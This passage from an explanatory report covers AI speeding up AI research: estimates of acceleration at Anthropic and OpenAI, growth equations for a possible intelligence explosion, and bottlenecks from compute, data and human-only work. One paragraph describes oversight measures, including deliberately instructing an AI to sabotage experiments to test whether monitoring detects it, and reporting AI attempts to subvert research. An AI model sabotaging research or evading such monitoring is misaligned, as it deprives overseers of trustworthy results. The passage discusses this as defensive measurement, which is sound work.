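The result depends heavily on the exponent for labour, which nobody has measured well. Redwood Research regards 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible alternatives to 0.55. With 0.7, doubling the speed of AI progress takes staff who work 3.7 times as fast, and with 0.3 it takes staff who work 21 times as fast. Anthropic's figure of 40 times corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25, which would mean that research depends far more on compute than on people. Redwood Research suggests instead that the survey mostly captured a general impression, and that Anthropic never treated its fourfold result as a real acceleration of that size. Redwood Research guessed at the time that serial labour was accelerated about 1.55 times, which by its formula would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

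In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Later events have made that position hard to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and considered a value above twofold plausible. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of AI progress as a capability threshold if AI is the likely cause. After reading the private version, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

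That review was part of a larger assessment. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with access to unpublished benchmark scores, data on compute and headcount, and about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate increased 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

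METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI has always done better than on open-ended work.

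The estimate surprised people who had thought hard about the question, including Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 and had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Mowshowitz adds that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could still see progress at the old rate, apart from a single jump at Mythos Preview. That interpretation is difficult to maintain once the unreleased models are included.

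If the pace of AI progress really has doubled, the formulas can also be used in reverse to estimate the labour acceleration behind it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) does this with equal exponents for labour and compute. Doubling the pace of progress then requires research to be two to three times as fast, and squaring that gives a labour acceleration of four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff now informally report about twelve.

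Cotra regards the match between ten and twelve as surprisingly good, but it is weak support because ten comes from an assumed formula and twelve from self-reports. The change since April is better evidence against Anthropic's original claim. Staff estimates of their own productivity have roughly tripled, from four to twelve, and progress has apparently doubled. If doubling progress took a tenfold increase in those estimates, a threefold increase would not have been enough. But twelve is probably too high as well. By Redwood Research's formula, staff who worked twelve times as fast would speed up AI progress almost threefold, which is at the top of METR's range.

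### What AI systems still do badly

AI systems are best at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. The test shows how fast models have improved at this task, but real training code can be sped up much less.

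AI systems are still weakest at choosing what to do. In one project, Anthropic asked Claude agents to work on an open question in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. At OpenAI, high-level planning still makes up a minimal share of what coding agents write.

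Anthropic has tried to test judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's answer better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

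This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. Combining the two sets gives a win rate of roughly 42%, but good and bad decisions are not equally common in real research. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is still meaningful, because both models were tested on the same moments.

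Debugging is no longer clearly a weakness of AI systems. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would have taken a person two or three days. One team at OpenAI has stopped holding help sessions for researchers because so few came. Harder faults still get through. Anthropic estimates that automatic review by Claude would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public website. One employee, who has handed over much of the work, describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

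Reliability also falls as tasks get longer. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI in the six months before its September report involved at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, a separate Claude model judged that Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but the rest still needed someone who could recognize that the work had gone wrong.

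### What companies could measure

Nearly all these figures measure how much work AI does rather than how well people keep track of it. In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 measurements of both in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They ask companies to track how much research AI has taken over, whether this automation speeds up safety research as much as capability research, and how it affects oversight.

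For the first, they suggest tracking the number of researchers, the division of compute among activities, and the share of research spending that goes to compute instead of people. Replacing staff with AI agents would change all three, even if nobody at the company could estimate their own productivity. For the second, a company can compare AI's performance on safety and capability tasks, or ask the teams doing each kind of work how much AI helps them. A productivity figure for the whole company would not show any difference between safety and capability work.

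Some proposed measures of oversight are simple records of which actions AI systems may take without human approval, how far AI takes part in major decisions, and how much time researchers spend checking its work. A more ambitious measure is to regularly review code and analyses that AI produced, to find out how many had defects and how closely anyone had checked them. A company could also instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a copy of its research environment and count how often its monitoring detected the sabotage.

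Chan and colleagues do not ask companies to publish everything, because some measurements are commercially sensitive. Companies might report incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert real research only to governments, in confidence, and governments could then release totals for the whole industry. Chan and colleagues also consider combining measurements more important than any single one. If AI takes part in more of a company's major decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, the company has a problem that nobody could see from either number alone.

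## When automated research would speed itself up

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, but this may be a one-time increase. A tool that doubles every researcher's output raises the pace of progress once. The pace keeps rising only if the better models speed up research again, by enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists study this with an equation they first developed for growth in the whole economy.

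### The growth equation

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same result, *A* has tripled. Let *E* stand for research labour. The equation is

dA/dt = A<sup>1−b</sup> × E<sup>l</sup>

The left side is the amount by which *A* rises per unit of time. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

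growth rate of A = E<sup>l</sup> / A<sup>b</sup>

The exponent *l* measures how much extra labour speeds up software progress. If *l* is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If *b* is 1, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth once *A* has doubled.

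While people do the research, a company has to keep hiring to maintain its pace. With *l* = 0.7 and *b* = 1, it needs 2.7 times as many researchers each time *A* doubles, because 2.7<sup>0.7</sup> is 2.

Full automation supplies extra labour without any hiring. If AI software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* doubles whenever *A* does. In symbols, E = kA, where *k* is a constant. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, substitute this into the equation, which gives

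growth rate of A = k<sup>l</sup> × A<sup>l−b</sup>

Each doubling of *A* now doubles the labour. With *l* = 0.7 and *b* = 1, maintaining the same growth rate would take 2.7 times as much labour, so progress slows down. With *l* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01, it would take only 1.65 times as much, so progress accelerates. In general, growth speeds up when the ratio *r* = *l*/*b*, known as the returns to research effort, is greater than 1. When *r* is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady percentage rate.

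The same ratio is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. We can therefore estimate *r* from the past, when people did the research.

The step from *A* to *E* is less certain than the algebra. It is exact when *A* measures how efficiently a company can run its models. But most of the data are about training efficiency, and more efficient training gives a company a better model rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to training efficiency, which they admit is questionable.

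### Two cases in numbers

The values 1.40 and 1.01 are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. The table compares them with an *r* of 0.7. In each case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double through better software alone.

| Doubling of *A* | *l* = 1.40, *b* = 1.01 (*r* = 1.39) | *l* = 0.7, *b* = 1 (*r* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
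| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Sixth | 1.2 months | 12.7 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 23.8 months |
| All nine together | about 17 months | about 107 months |

When *r* is 1.39, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, because 2<sup>−0.39</sup> is 0.76. After nine doublings, software is 512 times as good and progress is more than ten times as fast, so a year's progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. Progress never stops, but nine doublings take almost nine years, compared with less than three and a half at a constant pace.

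In the fast case, the equation breaks down soon after the ninth doubling, because the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 19 months. In practice, *r* has to fall below 1 at some point because there is a limit to what any software can do on a given set of chips.

The figure of 17 months also depends on more than *r*. The difference between *l* and *b* determines how quickly progress accelerates, and 1.40 is implausibly high for *l*, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If *l* is instead 0.6, which allows for duplicated work, and *r* is still 1.39, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before. Progress then takes about three years to become ten times as fast, rather than a year and a half.

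But both calculations start from today's pace and leave out the jump in labour that full automation would bring. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. A model produces about 500,000 tokens in an attempt of up to eight hours at an AI research task. OpenAI's daily output is therefore equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Even with steeply diminishing returns, so much extra labour would probably make the first doubling take much less than 4.5 months.

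### Estimating r from the past

The averages in the table come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used existing estimates of how fast software improved in each field, and measured research labour by the number of published papers, which is only a stand-in. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

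Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that does not rely on counting papers. If software improves at a steady rate, *r* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They estimate that after 2022, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute accounts for roughly two-thirds of research costs, so the inputs together grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency, the measure of software quality, grew about threefold a year, which implies an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

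Neither method measures the inputs well. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on a technique that came largely from computer vision, so counting language papers misses some of the research behind it. Counting only OpenAI's spending misses academic research. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of *r*. But much academic work is irrelevant to language models, and nobody knows how much of it to include.

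Other omissions suggest that *r* is higher than estimated. Most estimates count only improvements in pre-training and leave out better post-training and better tools for AI agents. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, which undervalues it if no number of ordinary researchers can match an excellent one.

The strongest reason to think the estimates are too high is that compute grew rapidly throughout the period they cover. Some of the apparent gains from research may have come from the extra compute, or may require it. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if a lack of compute holds research back, the effective value of *r* could be a third of their estimates, which would put all of them below 1.

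The equation may also fail when labour grows very fast. Economists have tested it on economies where research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, but full automation could multiply them by thousands. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the standard equation allows research to be divided among ever more workers. Each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether it adds ten researchers or ten billion. In reality, some experiments have to wait for the results of others. This doesn't rule out an explosion, but one could come later than the equation suggests.

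### The case for an r above 1

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known empirical case that *r* may be high enough in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They explain the condition with an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they take three papers and then four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed rises more slowly than the number of researchers.

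They then collect estimates of *r* from several kinds of software, many of them from research described in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* The central estimate is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method of planning and scheduling), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. A rougher calculation for algorithms in general suggests an *r* of about 4, because the typical algorithm became 28% more efficient a year on large problems while the number of programmers grew about 7% a year. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, the closest of these to modern AI.

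They put *r* between 1 and 4 after allowing for post-training and new capabilities, then reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 because compute would stay fixed. That range supports their cautious conclusion that a software-driven explosion is plausible, but it doesn't support a stronger one. Its midpoint is above 1 mainly because they roughly doubled the measured value to account for post-training and doubled it again for new capabilities, and both adjustments are guesses.

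Eth and Davidson also show that progress can be very fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. Suppose full automation cuts the doubling time to one month and *r* is 0.7. If we ignore duplicated work, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times as good in ten months, even though progress slows throughout. People who had prepared only for an explosion could be just as unready for this.

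### Three or ten years of progress in one

Progress could accelerate and then slow down again after either a small or a large gain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates how large the gain would be. It estimates a roughly 60% chance that AI would make at least three years of progress within one year of full automation, and a roughly 20% chance that it would make at least ten. A year of progress means the gain in a typical recent year from better software and more compute combined. Three such years are roughly the distance from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or from there to OpenAI's o3. Because the simulation holds compute constant and attributes half of past progress to software, software would have to make six years of its usual progress in one year to produce three years of overall progress.

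The simulation combines three main guesses. The first is that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The second is that *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is that training can become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient before it reaches its limits, with *r* falling towards zero as it approaches them.

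Forethought reaches its median of 1.2 for *r* by adjusting the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. It doubles this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raises it to 4 to include post-training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because there would be no extra compute for experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy ideas that appear at each new scale of hardware. Finally, it subtracts 0.5 because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI can do all the research. Each step is a judgement, and a modest change to one of them would move the result below 1.

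The headline probabilities depend mostly on the size of the initial speed-up and little on *r*, because the effects of high and low values of *r* nearly cancel out. If *r* were exactly 1 and there were no ceiling, software progress would continue at its new pace all year. An initial speed-up of at least sixfold would then be enough for three years of progress, which has a 60% probability under Forethought's range for the initial speed-up. Ten years of progress would need at least a twentyfold speed-up, which has a 17% probability. The full simulation gives similar probabilities of 57% and 18%.

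The evidence about that jump is thin. Forethought assumes that each human researcher is replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Five researchers who considered this scenario gave answers that imply about a tenfold speed-up in software progress. Combining their estimates for the separate sources of the speed-up gives 28-fold, and a simple formula gives 15-fold. Forethought chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. It doesn't trust the exact probabilities but considers the general picture useful. In that picture, a year in which AI progresses three times as fast as now is quite likely, ten times as fast is possible, and thirty times as fast would probably take a new kind of AI.

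### Acceleration without full automation

Full automation has not happened, so estimates that assume it cannot tell us whether research has already begun to speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that applies while people still do part of the work. They follow one trip around the loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the result when the input rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

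return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is *r* again, but the inputs now include compute as well as labour. In the special case of full automation, as in the growth equation, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to research effort. The other two terms then multiply to 1, so the condition is that *r* exceeds 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and compute. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how capability responds to better algorithms. Among past models, 1% more training compute goes with an extra 0.065 points on the index. They define capability as the exponential of the index, so 0.065 points counts as a 6.5% increase in capability, and the elasticity is 6.5. They assume that better algorithms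 help as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute. The remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

Counting in doublings gives the same result. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If the return is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress will slow. Models therefore have to double research effort with every 4.5 points they gain, a continuous rate of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

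Nobody has measured how much each point raises productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. The condition would have required an almost twelvefold gain, so on this evidence AI research was not yet speeding itself up in a self-sustaining way.

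The 9% is probably too high for that period. Under the Redwood Research formula, staff who work four times as fast make research only 2.15 times as fast, which lowers the figure to about 5% a point. The calculation also combines one model's score with a staff survey about another, Mythos Preview.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is still increasing. Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about twelve times, up from four. If both numbers were accurate, research effort would have tripled, and the condition would hold if the models had gained less than about 7 points over the same period. Both numbers are probably inflated, but the comparison shows how quickly the answer could change.

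The 15% is even less certain, because it depends on the annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. The table repeats the calculation for several published estimates of that gain, assuming research inputs triple each year.

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
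| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If it is right, even the 9% estimate is above the threshold and self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. If the gain is 1.5-fold, that acceleration is a long way off. Research inputs may also be growing much faster than threefold now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If inputs grow faster but efficiency does not, the return to research falls and the threshold rises.

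The elasticity of 6.5 may not hold if compute stops growing. Some of the best algorithms of the past decade help large models much more than small ones, so better algorithms might then add less to capability than the past relationship suggests. Epoch AI also changed the statistical method behind its index in November 2026, so anyone applying the threshold to new scores will have to re-estimate the elasticity.

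Even if the condition holds, it may not hold for long. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's cost by 90% cuts the total by 45%, and even making it free would cut the total only by half. Acceleration could also be limited to tasks that a program can check, including many in AI research, while other abilities improve at the old rate.

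### More AI researchers or better ones

All the estimates so far reduce AI progress to a single number. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that this hides two requirements. Efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips, and capability determines what share of research tasks they can do. The usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model in which neither efficiency nor capability can replace the other.

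If only efficiency improves, a company has ever more AI researchers, but they all get stuck on the same tasks. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same number of AI researchers across them. The efficiency and capability requirements each have their own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. In the model, some share of tasks always remains for people, but an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough.

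Some experimental evidence supports the idea that having more AI researchers is not enough. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people compete publicly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labour kept producing improvements for much longer. The experiment covered one narrow task and used models from mid-2026, but it suggests that ten times as many AI researchers may add very little.

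Tadepalli estimates capability returns by combining METR's time horizons with how long different research tasks take people. The estimate is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), while efficiency returns are 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both central estimates are above 1, but an explosion occurs in only 49% of the simulations because both conditions have to hold at once. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so 49% is more likely to be too high than too low.

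Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* uses a different method and reaches almost the same number, about a 50% chance that software improvements alone can keep AI progress accelerating. The agreement is not strong evidence that the true chance is near one half, because the estimates draw on much of the same data and any method that produces a wide range centred near 1 will put the probability near 50%.

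Better data could narrow that range considerably. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing everything else would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. AI companies could estimate this rate much better than outsiders because they know how much compute they use to train each model.

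### Loops through chips and the wider economy

A company's supply of compute could also grow. AI could help to design better chips, and the money that AI earns already pays for more of them. Forethought estimates about a 65% chance that improvements in chip technology alone could sustain acceleration, and about an 80% chance for increases in chip production. These loops are more likely to work than the software loop, but they are slower because they depend on building factories.

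*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the loops in one model of the economy. Better technology raises output, people invest part of the output in more compute and research, and this improves technology further. Their summary of the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, reports that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, and that automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Hardware research matters most, and automating a task there contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because past research on chips has produced unusually large gains for the effort put in.

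The 13% threshold is low partly because the model allows plentiful AI work to make up for scarce human work. If the remaining human tasks limit overall progress, automation gives a boost that fades. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive in that case, but only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

The model also doesn't forecast when growth would take off. In a simple simulation with all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors automated, output becomes infinite within six years. But an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach that point, and its early growth would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary boom.

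## Limits from compute, data and work only people can do

The growth equation treats labour as the only input to research. But a company with millions of AI researchers would still need chips for experiments, data for training and people for work the AI could not do. A shortage of any of these could stop progress from accelerating even if *r* is above 1.

### More researchers, same number of chips

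Suppose a company doubles its research staff but buys no new chips. If the new researchers mostly wait for a turn on the machines, labour and compute are complements, meaning that more of one adds little without more of the other. But careful researchers may choose better experiments, or learn from a small experiment what a large one would have shown. To the extent that they can, labour and compute are substitutes.

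Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases and compute stays the same, assuming the two matter equally at the start.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times the effort | 266 times | 250,000 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
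| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | no gain | no gain | no gain |

When σ is below 1, research effort cannot rise above a certain limit, however many researchers are added. The Redwood Research formula for the pace of research assumes σ is exactly 1.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how AI companies respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company that can easily substitute compute for researchers will respond by using much more compute per researcher. If wages double relative to the price of compute and compute per researcher quadruples, σ is 2. If compute per researcher rises by only 41%, σ is 0.5. The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which combine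 estimates of headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute.

This method gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes. But frontier models grew enormously over the decade, and experiments may have to grow with them to stay informative. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, counting how many experiments close to the size of a frontier training run a company could afford. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

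If σ is above 1, an explosion from software alone depends on *r*, as before. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get so much easier to find as software improves that even a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. More efficient algorithms do not remove the problem, because they improve the frontier model as much as they improve the experiments, and the experiments then have to keep up with a better model.

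Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same every year, although that number is supposed to be one of the inputs. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation that produced −0.10, so the equation's almost perfect fit to the data is weak evidence for it. The ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments and other development work as on final training runs. A wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The other estimate, 2.58, drops to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently.

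### Improvements that need scale

The history of AI algorithms offers some evidence on whether experiments must grow with frontier models. An earlier analysis found that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small models with and without particular improvements. Together, the improvements they tested increased training efficiency less than tenfold.

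Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain in improvements that help large models more than small ones. The Transformer needed about one-eighth as much compute as the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and only 1/29 as much to reach a better level. If that trend continues up to the size of 2023's training runs, the switch to Transformers made training about 350 times as efficient. A better division of compute between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gain that they could reconstruct. At small scale, the total gain since 2012 might be only about twentyfold.

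The figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and frontier models have many billions. But if they are even roughly right, a company whose compute stopped growing would also lose much of its software progress. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and compute. With compute fixed at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more chips.

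Growing compute also distorts measurements of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains the same kind of Transformer every year, with more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, even though they had not changed. This effect may have inflated estimates of *r*.

The main reply is that researchers can predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already do this with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs that predict how performance changes with model size, data and compute. These laws have a mixed record. An influential 2020 scaling law led developers to spend too much of their extra compute on larger models and too little on data. A 2022 study corrected it, and that correction is the source of the 3.7-fold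 gain above. The 2020 law was wrong partly because it was fitted to models that were too small. Small tests might also make a valuable method look useless, since some methods could hurt performance at small scale but improve it at large scale.

Predicting frontier-scale results from small experiments would remove the compute limit only if the predictions kept improving, so that AI researchers learned more and more from experiments of a given size. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier size are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many, but Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion.

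Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reply, that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at the existing scale. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

Compute is still growing rapidly, so a compute bottleneck would make AI progress depend on that growth rather than end it. But the growth could slow. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

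### Running short of text

According to the corrected scaling law, developers should increase data and model size in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so four times as much compute calls for twice as much data. The training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so developers following the law would need about twice as much text each year, but human writing does not grow that fast. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

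Developers can get more out of the text they have by filtering it. One carefully selected dataset reportedly made training ten times as efficient, whereas most older web datasets differ in efficiency by no more than a factor of three. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from filtering probably comes only once.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a more lasting solution, because the model generates its own training data by attempting the problems. AI systems could also help create new problems for training. Much of AI research suits this approach, because an agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the model learns faster.

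Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend more on feedback from the real world, which can be slow, noisy and expensive. A program can often test code within seconds. To test a proposed drug, someone has to grow cells or treat animals, then wait, and an ambiguous result may mean repeating the experiment. These problems would matter less for a model that learned a great deal from each experiment, but current methods rely on very large numbers of attempts.

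### Narrow and broad capability

An AI system could therefore become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues call the ability to improve algorithms "narrow capability" and the abilities that matter to the wider economy "broad capability". Only narrow capability has to feed back into AI research for algorithms to keep improving faster and faster.

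Faster progress in algorithms speeds up the growth of broad capability only if better algorithms continue to raise it. If algorithms begin to improve twice as fast, but each improvement adds half as much to broad capability, broad capability grows at its old rate. That could happen if ordinary training is enough to surpass people at optimising code, but other skills need data that nobody can collect quickly. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence, disputing the common assumption that a system superhuman in every field would soon follow.

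The distinction may not last, because a system that is good only at AI research might discover a way for models to learn from a few examples, as people do. Progress in other fields would then no longer require huge amounts of data, and acceleration in narrow capability could quickly become broad. Narrow capability could also be dangerous in itself. Computer security has much in common with AI research, since it is mostly code and an attempted break-in either works or fails.

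### The share left to people

Some research tasks may remain beyond AI even if compute and data are plentiful. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

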